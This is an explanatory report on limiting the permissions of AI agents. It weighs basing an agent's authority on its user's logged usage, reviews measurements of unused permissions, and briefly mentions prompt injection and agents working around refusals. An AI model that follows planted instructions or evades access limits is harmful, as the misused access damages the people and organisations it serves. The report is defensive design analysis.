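# Granting AI agents only the permissions their users actually exercise

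## Granted, exercised and needed access

In computer security, access control determines which people and programs may use which resources, and what they may do with them. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, needs access before it can read a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill. Many agents take on all the access of the person they work for, because that is the easiest way to get it. People often have much more access than they use, so the agent gets permissions that neither it nor its user has reason to use. If the agent makes a mistake, or follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a document it reads (prompt injection), these extra permissions increase the damage it can do.

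One proposed remedy limits the agent to the permissions its user has exercised over some recent period, according to the logs. This is appealing because the logs already exist and nobody has to write a policy. Judging the proposal requires distinguishing between the access a user's employer has granted her, the access she uses, and the access a given piece of work requires, since "the access she has" can mean any of the three.

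### Permissions and who holds them

A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one resource or class of resources, so reading supplier invoices and deleting them are separate permissions. A person or program that can hold permissions is a principal. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline where a reservation agent might make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent might also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. That restriction depends on who the airline has decided should answer such requests, not on how often the reservation agent would print lists.

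*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps in checking a request. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization then decides whether that principal may take the requested action. An agent can therefore prove its identity and still lack permission for what it asks to do.

### How an agent comes by its authority

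An agent gets its authority either by delegation from a user or through an identity of its own, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). The crudest way to delegate is for users to give the agent a password or run it on their laptop under their own account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objects to both practices in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post. They let the agent impersonate the user and act with all of the user's broad access, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which of the two did what.

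A more orderly approach is OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning her password. The user consents, a server issues a token (a digital pass) with a stated scope and duration, and the application shows the token to the service it wants to use. A scope limits what the application may do for the user. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that it does not define what the user herself may do. The company's own access rules determine that. OAuth also doesn't distinguish the agent from the user by default. According to *AI Identity* (2026), using OAuth for agents without modification leads either to impersonation, in which the agent reuses the user's token, or to fixed keys that grant far too much access. The fix is an "on-behalf-of" exchange, in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token and the server issues a new token that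 names the two separately.

Naming both parties improves accountability but does not reduce the agent's powers. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that in a chain of agents passing work to one another, a record of who delegated to whom does not by itself narrow any agent's authority. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. A coding assistant with a broad, old-style access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs two read-only tools and access to that repository alone.

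An agent has inherited authority when it may do whatever its user may do. This arrangement has respectable defenders because the common alternative is worse. Many teams give the agent a service account, a single identity with wide access that handles everyone's requests. *Setting Permissions for AI Agents* (2025), published by Oso, a company that sells permission software, describes a payroll agent with such an account. An employee may see only her own salary, but the agent can see everyone's and might disclose them to her. With delegation, the agent exchanges the user's token for one for the service it needs, and the service applies the user's current permissions. The agent therefore cannot exceed its user's access, and it loses access when she does. Oso adds that an agent may well have less access than its user, and often should.

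NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the user or system that operates them. Someone must then decide which entitlements to list, and so how much less access the agent gets than its user. One option, which this report calls usage-based scoping, is to copy the list from the user's recent activity. An organisation that uses delegated tokens instead would get the same effect by limiting each token to that list.

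### Roles, rules and logs

Organisations seldom grant permissions one at a time. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "accounts payable", and everyone assigned to that role gets all of them. This saves labour but creates spare access, because the role has to cover whatever anyone in that position may have to do. People also tend to keep old roles when they change posts, which is known as entitlement creep. NIST lists entitlement creep, legacy technology and poor implementation among the sources of the broad role-based entitlements that remain a challenge.

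Attribute-based access control replaces the list with a rule. For each request, the system checks attributes of the person, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, an analyst may read an invoice if it belongs to her region and she asks during working hours. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider one standard of this type suitable for agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and policy updates triggered by events. However, rules make permissions harder to count. The analyst's permissions change as invoices arrive and with the time of day, so a count of them is valid only for a stated time.

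An audit log records who did what to which resource, and when. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many systems kept the date and time of the latest use of each file, and they thought the owner might use this record to discover unauthorised use. Usage-based scoping uses the same kind of record to decide which use to authorise. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. The log of what the user exercised then includes whatever her agent did, and a rule that bases permissions on the log would let the agent's past behaviour, including its mistakes, justify its future access. Applying the rule honestly therefore almost requires tokens that name the user and agent separately.

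### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information. The sixth, least privilege, holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accident or error. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions between them and leaves fewer to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They gave the military rule of "need to know" as an example.

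The test in that sentence is necessity, regardless of past use. An accountant who has not opened the tax archive since last spring still needs it for this year's return, while a clerk who browses his colleagues' salaries every week does not need them. Anyone who defends usage-based scoping by appeal to least privilege must therefore also assume that what people have lately used is a good guide to what their work, or their agent's work, requires. That may often be true, but it has to be checked against data.

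"Job" is also a loose word, since it can mean a whole position or a single piece of work. The difference hardly matters for a program that does one thing, but it matters a great deal for a general-purpose agent. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a permission set large enough for every task the agent supports will often exceed what any particular task requires. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably not have been bothered by the lack of a precise answer. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

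### Three sets

Three sets make the distinctions exact.

- **G**, granted access, contains every permission a person formally holds.
- **E(w)**, exercised access, contains the permissions that logs show she used during an observation window w, often the last 90 days.
- **N(t)**, needed access, contains the permissions that a legitimate task t requires.

E(w) is a subset of G because a request succeeds only if the user holds the permission it requires. This assumes that the system checks every access and that E(w) excludes refused requests and any permissions an administrator has since withdrawn. A longer window can add permissions to E(w), but only ones that are also in G.

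N(t) has no such tie to the other two, because it depends on the task. A task may require a permission that the user holds but has not used within the window, so that part of N(t) lies outside E(w). It may also require one she does not hold, as when her manager asks her for the first time to reconcile the books of a subsidiary whose ledger she cannot open. Part of N(t) then lies outside G. Delegating her permissions cannot supply it, so someone with authority over the ledger has to make a new grant.

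Now let H be the set of permissions the agent holds, and let A \ B stand for whatever is in A but not in B. Then:

over-privilege = H \ N(t)

under-privilege = N(t) \ H

Over-privilege is access the task does not need and that an error or an attacker could exploit. Under-privilege means the system refuses legitimate work. H equals G under inherited authority and E(w) under usage-based scoping. Because E(w) lies within G, moving from inheritance to usage-based scoping cannot increase over-privilege for a task or reduce under-privilege. The size of these effects does not follow from the definitions.

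Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakenly refusing access is safe because people notice it quickly, while mistakenly granted access may go unnoticed in normal use. This favours granting too little access rather than too much. The argument is somewhat weaker for agents, since an agent that is refused access may look for a way round the refusal. NIST warns that even tightly limited agents may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up stray credentials.

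Studies that measure over-privilege usually cannot observe N(t), so many of them count G \ E(w), access held but not used, instead. This count includes permissions needed for rare work and omits permissions that people exercise without needing them. High figures for unused access on phones and in the cloud may therefore overstate or understate over-privilege.

N(t) is a simplification, because a task seldom has only one set of requirements. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, consider an agent that prepares a report. It can process the approved records locally, or it can fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the report could be prepared with far fewer. They write Π_q(g) for the set of plans that reach quality q for goal g, and A(π) for the set of permissions that plan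 π requires. The planner should look for a plan in Π_q(g) with A(π) ⊆ G. N(t) is then shorthand for A(π) under some adequate plan. There may be no single smallest set, because one plan may need sensitive local data while another may disclose data to an outside company.

The same condition applies to usage-based scoping, with E(w) in place of G. The rule blocks a task only when no adequate plan fits within E(w). An agent whose first plan is refused may still have another adequate plan within E(w), so counting refused requests will tend to overstate how much work the rule prevents.

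### The invoice analyst

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in accounts payable holds 200 permissions. They cover invoices, supplier records, the payment system and various reporting tools, and some are left over from an earlier job. She used 20 of them in the last 90 days. She asks her agent to find out whether the company paid a certain supplier twice. Under a fixed plan, the task needs eight permissions. Seven are among the 20 she used. The eighth gives access to the archive of closed financial years, which she last consulted during the audit, more than 90 days ago.

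| Arrangement | Permissions the agent holds | Idle during the task | Needed but missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inherited authority | 200 | 192 | 0 |
| Usage-based scoping | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Exact task-based scoping | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Usage-based scoping cuts the idle permissions from 192 to 13, or by 93%. Of the 180 permissions it withholds, 179 are irrelevant to the task and one is essential. With only seven of the eight permissions it needs, the agent stops at the archive or, worse, reports that there was no double payment after checking only the current year. The company had already decided that the analyst may read the archive, so the refusal comes only from the scoping rule.

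The last row of the table is an ideal. A real task-based system grants the permissions that a person or program estimates the task needs, and a wrong estimate of N(t) can leave the agent with idle permissions, missing ones or both. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent may discover what it needs only after seeing some intermediate results. The analyst's 20 permissions are also an estimate, based on her past activity instead of the task.

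All these counts depend on what one treats as a single permission. If "read supplier invoices" is one permission, the analyst's use of it yesterday covers an invoice that arrives tomorrow. But if each invoice is a separate resource, nobody has used tomorrow's invoice yet, and usage-based scoping would keep the agent from all new work. Raw counts also give every permission the same weight, however dangerous it is. The 13 permissions the analyst's agent keeps could include the right to change a supplier's bank details. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or who may do what), so one unused administrative permission counts as much as nine unused read permissions.

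## The argument for tying an agent's authority to past use

Companies that sell permission software have publicly argued for limiting agents to the access people actually use. In Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto*, Graham Neray, the company's cofounder and chief executive, describes an implicit bargain in which security teams knew that employees had too much access, but companies kept their broad roles because cleaning them up cost more than the occasional breach. Neray thinks this made sense while only people held the access, because people have some judgement, work slowly and go home at night. Agents lack that judgement and do not stop, so he considers the same spare access far more dangerous when agents hold it.

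Neray rejects inherited authority and is also unimpressed by the usual remedies. He thinks credentials that expire quickly don't help much, because an agent can do more damage in ten minutes than a person can in a year. Many companies have instead restricted their agents so tightly that the agents are useless. Neray wants software that goes through every entitlement and access log, finds what people actively use, and continually removes the rest to "pare access down to observed usage".

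According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with the data-security company Cyera, workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days. The proposal is based on this figure, and the report advises companies not to give agents that unused access. Both firms sell products for the problem they describe. Oso's documentation, for instance, describes an "automated least privilege" feature, in private beta, that recommends permission cuts and can enforce restrictions automatically. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to state its premises and check each one.

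Oso's position is also looser than usage-based scoping. The manifesto calls for the minimum access each task requires and for limits that respond to what is happening in a session. Oso's *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) adds temporary increases in access when an agent needs them. Strict usage-based scoping keeps only the part of this approach that requires no estimate of what the current task needs. It deserves separate treatment because Oso often equates use with need. Its research report found that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and concluded that they have ten times the access they "need".

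### Six premises

The case for usage-based scoping requires six premises:

1. People leave most of their granted access unused.
2. They do not need the access they have long left unused.
3. Human reviewers do not remove it.
4. An agent may use what its user left idle.
5. An agent limited to exercised access can still do its work.
6. Past use is a proper basis for authority.

The argument depends on all three premises. If people used most of their permissions, the rule would change little. If managers regularly removed permissions their staff did not need, an agent could safely inherit the rest. If agents never used idle permissions, withholding them would have no benefit. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the research, predicts that agents "will exercise every capability available to them", but the argument only requires that they sometimes use the idle ones.

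Premises 2 and 5 are easy to confuse, but premise 2 concerns the user's work and premise 5 concerns the agent's. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) asserts that companies can revoke access no one exercises "without anyone noticing". If users also delegate work to agents, that claim requires both premises to be true. But people often give an agent jobs they never got round to, such as checking ten years of invoices for duplicates. The user may have managed without the old invoices, but her agent can't do the job without them. Conversely, premise 2 is false of a user who needs the old invoices once a year, yet she may lose very little when her agent lacks access to them, because she keeps her own access and can open them when the agent asks.

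The first five premises are empirical, so measurements can support or undermine them, but measurements can't settle premise 6. Even if people's actions last quarter perfectly predicted their actions next quarter, the prediction would include their snooping as well as their work, and nobody would conclude that the snooping should continue.

### Use as a source of authority, or as evidence

Premise 6 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, use creates the agent's authority. The agent may read the archive because its user read it within the observation window, and no further justification is necessary. On the second, the company's grant remains the source of authority, and use is only evidence of how much of that grant the work requires. If G is the granted access, E(w) is the exercised access and H is the access the agent holds, the first reading sets H = E(w). The second requires H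 to lie within G and lets whoever chooses H weigh E(w) against other information.

A defender of the rule could correctly object that nobody holds the first reading, since E(w) is always part of G. This separates usage-based scoping from a cruder practice in SELinux, a security system for Linux that logs the operations it refuses. A tool called Audit2allow turns those log entries into rules that would permit the operations. O'Reilly's *Using Audit2allow* warns that an administrator who accepts these rules blindly may authorise an operation that somebody was prohibited from attempting. Usage-based scoping counts only successful requests, so a refused attempt cannot produce a permission. The first reading still survives in a milder form, in which use alone decides what the agent receives within the grant, and continued use keeps the permission in place indefinitely.

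Cloud providers have mostly built their tools on the second reading. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes software that compares each person's roles with the permissions they used over the last 90 days and suggests removing or replacing roles that are too broad. It never suggests an increase, except for accounts that Google's own services use. An administrator must review each suggestion and apply or dismiss it. A machine-learning model also identifies permissions that a person has not used lately but will probably need, so non-use alone does not determine what the software suggests removing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise recommends basing cuts to agents' permissions on usage records, and it considers both automated analysis and periodic human review necessary. Oso's *What is Least Privilege?*, by contrast, describes software that reduces privilege over time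 "without manual review".

Parkinson and colleagues give the clearest statement of the view that recurrent use is evidence of operational need. In their design, an agent holds a small permanent set of permissions and borrows others for limited periods. If it has borrowed the same permission in at least θ of its last n tasks, the system proposes adding that permission to the permanent set. If it has not used a permanent permission during a review window, the system proposes removing it. The owner decides in both cases. They write that recurrent use does not show that it is safe for the agent to hold a permission permanently. A company might let an agent write to a database for ten minutes at a time but refuse to let it keep that permission overnight.

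### Four hard cases

Real employees have misused their access like the clerk who browses his colleagues' salaries. In 2018 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began investigating a hospital in Washington State after a report that 23 security guards had used their logins to open patients' medical records without a job-related purpose. The breach affected 419 people, and the hospital agreed to pay $240,000, according to *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023). If past use determined an agent's permissions, guards who had snooped in patients' records would get agents that could read those records too, while guards who had never looked would not.

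The evidence reading avoids this result, but only with information from outside the log. A log entry records that a guard opened a file and when, but seldom why. Someone who knows what guards do has to notice that their work does not require medical records. Inherited authority would do no better here, since the guards' logins already gave them access to the files. But usage-based scoping fails to remove the access that most needed removing, and a company that believed it had cut its agents down to what people "really need" might look less hard for such cases.

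Records of permission use can be misleading even when everybody behaves well. Google Cloud counts a permission as used when a program only checks whether it has the permission, or when a person opens a settings page that happens to display the information the permission protects.

An administrator's emergency deletion right presents the opposite problem, because there is good reason for the access but no record of use. Companies that use Microsoft's identity system, for example, keep emergency accounts for when ordinary administrators cannot sign in, and Microsoft tells them to exempt these credentials from automated cleanup for lack of use. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, tells organisations to disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity, but the script logic in its *Enterprise users* skips emergency accounts. Both Microsoft and ASD evidently consider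 non-use a poor reason to remove such access.

Suppose an administrator needs a permission only in emergencies, which arrive at random, on average once every three years. The chance of no emergency in a 90-day window is e^(−90/1095), or about 92%, so a lack of use barely distinguishes this administrator from one who never needs the permission. For a permission that would be used about once a week if it were needed, the chance of 90 days without use is roughly three in a million, so a lack of use is very strong evidence that it isn't needed. A rule that applies the same window to every permission ignores this difference in the strength of the evidence.

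The administrator should probably keep her deletion right, but that does not mean her agent should have it. Most companies would not want an agent to have a standing power to delete production systems. Usage-based scoping would normally withhold that power, but only because the administrator had not used it recently, which is the wrong reason. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days, including whether they can perform administrative tasks. If an administrator tested her own deletion right on the same schedule, each test would give her agent the right for another 90 days.

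A new employee's log is empty, so E(w) is empty too, and on the first reading her agent may do nothing. She would have to do each kind of work by hand before she could delegate it, which is awkward when the agent is supposed to help her learn the job. An established employee has the same problem whenever her duties change. On the second reading, an empty log is just missing evidence, and the company can base the agent's permissions on something else. Google Cloud's software waits for 90 days of data by default before it recommends any change, and the original grant stays in place in the meantime. Administrators can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for some roles, though the recommendations may be less accurate.

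*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could adjust a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task, unlike most work given to people, arrives as text that software can read, so a system can estimate the necessary permissions when someone assigns the work. It can do this even on a new employee's first morning, when there is no past use to draw on. The estimate may be wrong, but so may one based on past use.

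When people share an account, its log doesn't show who did what. If three people share a login, the log combines everything they did. One of them may only read invoices while another approves payments, and an agent working for the first would receive the second's powers. Sharing logins is fairly common. In *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, 59.2% of the medical students who answered reported opening patients' electronic records with a login that a health professional had supplied. Agents make the problem worse. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities.

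If use creates authority, it must be a specific person's use, and the log of a shared account doesn't show who used each permission. The log may still show that nobody has used a permission for months, which would support removing it from the account. But until the company has separated the users, the log can't support giving the remaining permissions to any one person's agent.

The first reading gives a bad answer in all four cases, and I see no way to repair it without considering the purpose of the access, as the second reading does. Premise 6 should therefore be limited to the claim that past use is proper evidence for deciding which part of a grant to pass on. This makes the proposal less appealing, because the logs are no longer enough. Somebody also has to know which permissions are for emergencies and which habits are bad.

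### Whose use counts

Once past use is treated only as evidence, there is no reason to consult only the user's history. Her log is the natural starting point when the agent will take over work she already does. It is less informative when the agent does new work, or does her existing work in a different way, for instance by querying a database whose contents she saw only in monthly reports.

Colleagues' records can fill some of the gaps. Google's model learns from patterns across many users. If people who use permissions A and B usually also use C, it may infer that someone who has used A and B will need C. That would help the new employee after her first few tasks, and it might have preserved the invoice analyst's access to closed financial years if others in her position had consulted them recently. Microsoft's access review tools work differently. One feature recommends removing anyone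 who has not signed in for 30 days. Another recommends removing a group member who is far from the others in the organisation chart, regardless of what that person has used. In Microsoft's example, the software recommends denying access to a man in the personal-care division because everyone else in the group works in cosmetics, though he may be the one person whose job is to connect the two divisions.

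Colleagues can also share a bad habit. When 23 guards were opening medical records, comparing them with one another would have made the practice look like an ordinary part of the job. A colleague's use may be reasonable evidence of what a job requires, but it is hard to see how it could give another person authority, let alone her agent.

The agent's own record is in one respect the best evidence, because it shows which permissions the agent uses in its work. Oso's product documentation describes a feedback loop based on agents' observed access patterns, and AWS advises customers to generate narrow policies for agent roles from usage data. Neray makes the related point in the manifesto that reading thousands of files a minute is normal for an agent but alarming in a person, so a company may learn little about the agent from a baseline of human behaviour.

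An agent needs some access before it can build up a record of use, so the company must choose its first permissions on other grounds. Oso's research report suggests starting agents in read-only mode and using their logs to adjust permissions later. Read-only access is safer, but it isn't enough for an agent whose first job is to pay a bill. The company must also keep the agent's mistakes out of the evidence. Otherwise, if a planted instruction leads the agent to search the whole customer database, that search may be counted as a sign that the agent needs such access. Basing permissions on the user's own history avoids this problem if the log separates the user's actions from the agent's.

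### Whether grants deserve more respect than logs

The strongest defence of formal grants is that an accountable person decided on them. A manager who grants access can consider how sensitive the data are, whether one person should be able to both create and approve a payment, and what the law allows. If something goes wrong, investigators can ask her for her reasons, whereas a usage log would show them only that the user had done something similar before. Microsoft (2026) builds its advice on agents around this accountability. It recommends that each agent have a named owner and an explicit purpose, and that a company be able to establish after an incident who authorised an action, under what role, and whether it was within the intended scope.

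Some rules require a fresh decision to continue access, even when people use it constantly. Under the Australian government controls that Microsoft summarises, privileged access ends after 45 days of inactivity. It also ends after 12 months, however often it is used, unless someone revalidates it. The controls therefore treat use as evidence of need, but not as enough to justify keeping access. Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people notice mistaken refusals sooner than mistaken grants supports this approach.

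Proponents argue that many of the permissions people hold do not reflect a considered decision. In an example from Google Cloud, Anita receives the Project Editor role when a project starts, which gives her more than two thousand permissions. The administrator may have granted them because she did not understand what Anita needed. Oso and Cyera report that, in the business applications they studied, companies manage over 80% of access through static profiles, which are fixed bundles of permissions. Cyera adds that a quarter of users depend entirely on a profile that somebody set up years ago and never trimmed. Microsoft also acknowledges that teams give agents broad roles because it is quick, then grant even broader ones when the work expands.

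This reply shows that a grant is often poor evidence of need. Nobody looked at Anita's two thousand permissions and judged that her job required each one, so her log is probably a better guide to her work than her role is. But the reply does not show that her log can replace the grant as the source of authority. The company can still ask the administrator to explain or withdraw the permissions she gave, however careless she was. And if Anita starts using a permission she received by accident, her use does not mean that anyone decided she should have it.

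A better argument for relying on past use is that a company could adopt usage-based scoping as a formal policy, approved by a named senior manager. Every agent's authority would then come from an accountable decision, and past use would only be the criterion it applies. So the rule is not illegitimate in principle. But the manager has approved a formula without looking at the permissions it will pass on, which is how Anita became a Project Editor. If bundles granted without thought deserve little deference, so does a list that a program copies from a log. The policy would deserve more deference if someone checked the list it produced for each agent, which is feasible because a person can read a list of 20 permissions.

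Neither the grant nor the log records what the user wants an agent to do. Auth0, another company that sells access-control software, objects in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) that an agent with inherited authority receives powers its user meant to exercise only selectively. The same objection applies to usage-based scoping. The analyst may have changed a supplier's bank details last month after telephoning the supplier to check, and she may not want an agent to do it. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* proposes deriving permissions from what the user asks for now and deleting them when the task ends. Her request would then authorise the agent, within the limits of her grant. But a request to "schedule a meeting" might or might not include booking a room and messaging the guests, and Auth0 admits that translating such requests into permissions is an unsolved problem.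 Past use could help with the translation, for example by showing that this user nearly always books a room.

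## How much granted access goes unused on phones and in the cloud

Premise 1 is that people don't use most of the access they are granted. Researchers and security companies have measured unused access in phone apps, cloud accounts, automated software builds and business applications, and their headline figures range from about 20% to 99.8%. Much of the spread arises because some report the share of programs with at least one unused permission, while others report the share of all permissions that went unused. If each of 100 apps holds ten permissions and uses nine, the first measure gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

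### Permissions that an app's code cannot use

Phone apps are convenient to study because each one lists the permissions its developer wants. On Android, Google's phone operating system, this list is in a file called the manifest. In 2011 a user had to accept the whole list to install an app. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) investigated whether developers asked for more permissions than their apps could use.

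The researchers first had to work out which permission each operation required, since Google documented the requirements for only 78 of the functions an app can call. They modified Android to record every permission check, then ran automatically generated test calls and wrote more by hand where the generator failed. The tests covered 85% of the interface and found 1,259 functions that needed a permission. Their tool, Stowaway, searched an app's compiled code for every protected operation it might perform, looked up the permissions those operations required and compared them with the permissions the app requested. If Stowaway could not tell whether an app would read a database or write to it, it assumed the app would do both. Stowaway therefore counted a permission as excess only when it found nothing in the code that might need it.

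Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) as having permissions they didn't need. In a separate group of 40 apps that the team also checked by hand, 39 of the 42 permissions it flagged were unnecessary, a false-positive rate of 7%. About a third of apps were therefore over-privileged, but they still used most of their access. Among the flagged apps whose code Stowaway could fully analyse, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

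Felt and colleagues traced many of the unneeded permissions to confusion. Developers mixed up permissions with similar names, copied wrong advice from message boards, or forgot to delete a permission they had needed only for testing. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% just opened the phone's own camera app, which already has that permission. Developers also had a reason to request too many permissions, because Android would not automatically install an update that requested additional ones. Removing permissions also takes effort. According to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), developers work under pressure to release features quickly, and their tools do not require them to remove obsolete permissions.

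More recently, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao, Xing et al., 2026) found that 1,952 of 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each (19.8%) declared at least one permission their code did not use. There were 3,497 unused declarations in total, an average of fewer than two per flagged app, and 40% of them concerned personal data. When the researchers examined 30 flagged apps by hand, 23 were over-privileged, so the real share may be nearer 15%, although they didn't estimate how many cases they had missed. They also could not analyse about 31% of the apps they had selected, mostly because large apps exceeded the time limit. Since the two studies used different tools and samples, the drop from 36% to 20% is weak evidence that developers have become more careful.

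Counting permissions instead of apps can make the problem look much larger. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) reports that American shopping apps declared about 20 permissions on average and left about 13, or roughly two thirds, unused. Some of the gap between this result and the others may come from permissions that Google's own services define, which are among the most common in the shopping apps but which Felt and colleagues left out. The shopping apps also contained code for an average of about eight permissions they had never declared, often because a developer had included a third-party library, so code that calls for a permission doesn't prove that the app needs it.

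### What apps do with the permissions they use

An app can use a permission constantly without the phone's owner wanting it to. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones ran a modified version of Android that logged every request for a protected resource, recording 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75% of requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and for 60% the screen was off.

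Many of these requests gave the app no sensitive data. For the 12 permissions the team examined most closely, which covered data such as location, text messages and browsing history, only 44% of the checks exposed any. An app may check a location permission, for example, only to find out whether Wi-Fi is on. A log of permission checks would therefore show more than twice as many uses as disclosures. Google Cloud's usage records have the same weakness.

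At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. In about half of those cases, they thought the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

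The participants were a small group answering a hypothetical question, and people can be wrong about what an app needs. AppFence, an earlier research system that withheld data from apps or gave them fake data, broke a third of the apps its developers tested. But even if the participants misjudged half of the requests they wanted to block, a good deal of the access the apps used would still be unwanted. A rule that kept all access recorded in the log would have kept this unwanted access too. The problem is probably worse for agents, which also do much of their work when nobody is watching.

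### Android's automatic grants and removals

Apps can also gain permissions without asking the user again. Android sorts related permissions into groups, and once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of an app that is allowed to read text messages so it can pick up login codes. A later version can gain permission to send messages too.

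They compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps and found that 17% had added a permission to a group they were already using. Tests on phones running Android 16 confirmed that these additions triggered no new prompt. The 17% comes from the apps' manifests, so it does not measure how many users had granted the earlier permission. But on a single test phone, Akanji and colleagues recorded 23 of these silent additions, by 13 apps, in 96 days. Users cannot easily undo them because the settings screen has one switch for the group, so someone who wants to stop an app from seeing her videos has to stop it from seeing her photos too.

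Android also removes permissions automatically, on a very large scale. Since Android 11, it has reset permissions that users grant through a prompt, such as access to the camera or location, if nobody has used the app for a few months. In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Google engineers Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that the company would extend this to phones running Android 6 to 10, starting in December 2021. The reset is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later, and users can turn it on for apps built for earlier versions. Android 12 also puts unused apps into "hibernation". According to The Register (2021), a hibernating app cannot run in the background or receive push notifications.

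This resembles usage-based scoping, but Android revokes permissions based on whether the owner opens the app, regardless of whether the app uses them. If a shopping app has been reading its owner's location every night but she last opened it in the spring, a log would show heavy use of the permission, yet Android would revoke it. Android's test is arguably better here because it measures what the person does. But it would not revoke the camera permission of an app she opens every day, even if the app has never used it.

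Google also had to allow exceptions to the reset. Some apps work in the background without anyone opening them, so their developers may ask the user to switch the reset off. Permissions that an employer has fixed by policy are exempt.

If Android removes an app's permissions, the phone's owner has to grant them again the next time she uses the app, according to Android Central's *Google's permissions auto-reset feature is coming to older Android phones* (2021). Visontay and Jiang do not report how often people do this, which would be valuable evidence on whether long-unused access is unnecessary. Even a high rate would need careful interpretation, since some people approve prompts out of habit. Mistakes are easy to fix, which is probably a large part of why Google could apply the rule to billions of phones. The owner is holding the phone and can restore access with a tap, but an agent may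 stop halfway through a job at night, when its user is not there to restore it.

### GitHub workflows under different definitions

The highest figure for over-privilege comes from GitHub workflows, which are scripts that programmers set up to run automatically when something happens in a repository. A typical workflow tests the code each time somebody proposes a change. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and classified 99.8% as over-privileged.

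Koishybayev and colleagues based the 99.8% figure on their judgment of what workflows should need, not on records of use. They reasoned that this kind of automation should usually need only to read the code and publish the finished software. They therefore counted a workflow as over-privileged if it had permission to change the repository's code, even if it used that access for a good reason, such as saving an automatic correction. GitHub at that time gave every workflow this permission unless the owner specified otherwise. The figure is strong evidence that almost nobody changed GitHub's default, but it is little evidence of how many workflows needed write access.

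A workflow consists of jobs, and a job consists of steps, many of which run code written by outsiders. Every step can use all of its job's permissions. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) used a different definition, calling a job over-privileged if at least one of its steps did not need all of those permissions. Using a public database of the permissions that common steps require, they estimated that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories were over-privileged. The true share could well be higher, because they had data on at most one step for just over half of the jobs.

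Moazen and colleagues then ran some of the jobs they had classified as over-privileged and recorded which permissions each step used. Of the 39 jobs that ran successfully, 38 were over-privileged. But some of the unused permissions only allowed a step to read a public repository, which anyone can read. When they ignored three such permissions, the number of over-privileged jobs fell from 38 to 14.

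The lower count is more informative about risk, and it is still worryingly high. In a further 42 over-privileged jobs from the most popular repositories, Moazen and colleagues rated 59% of the excess permissions as high or critical severity, meaning that a misbehaving step could, for example, alter the code or publish a tampered package. In jobs with write access, an average of six steps had that access but only one needed it.

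Parkinson and colleagues cite the 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows, along with Microsoft's finding that cloud identities use 1% of their permissions, as evidence that least privilege is rarely achieved. They are probably right, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's is based on what identities did, whereas the GitHub figure is based on what workflows were allowed to do and what the researchers behind it thought the workflows should be allowed to do.

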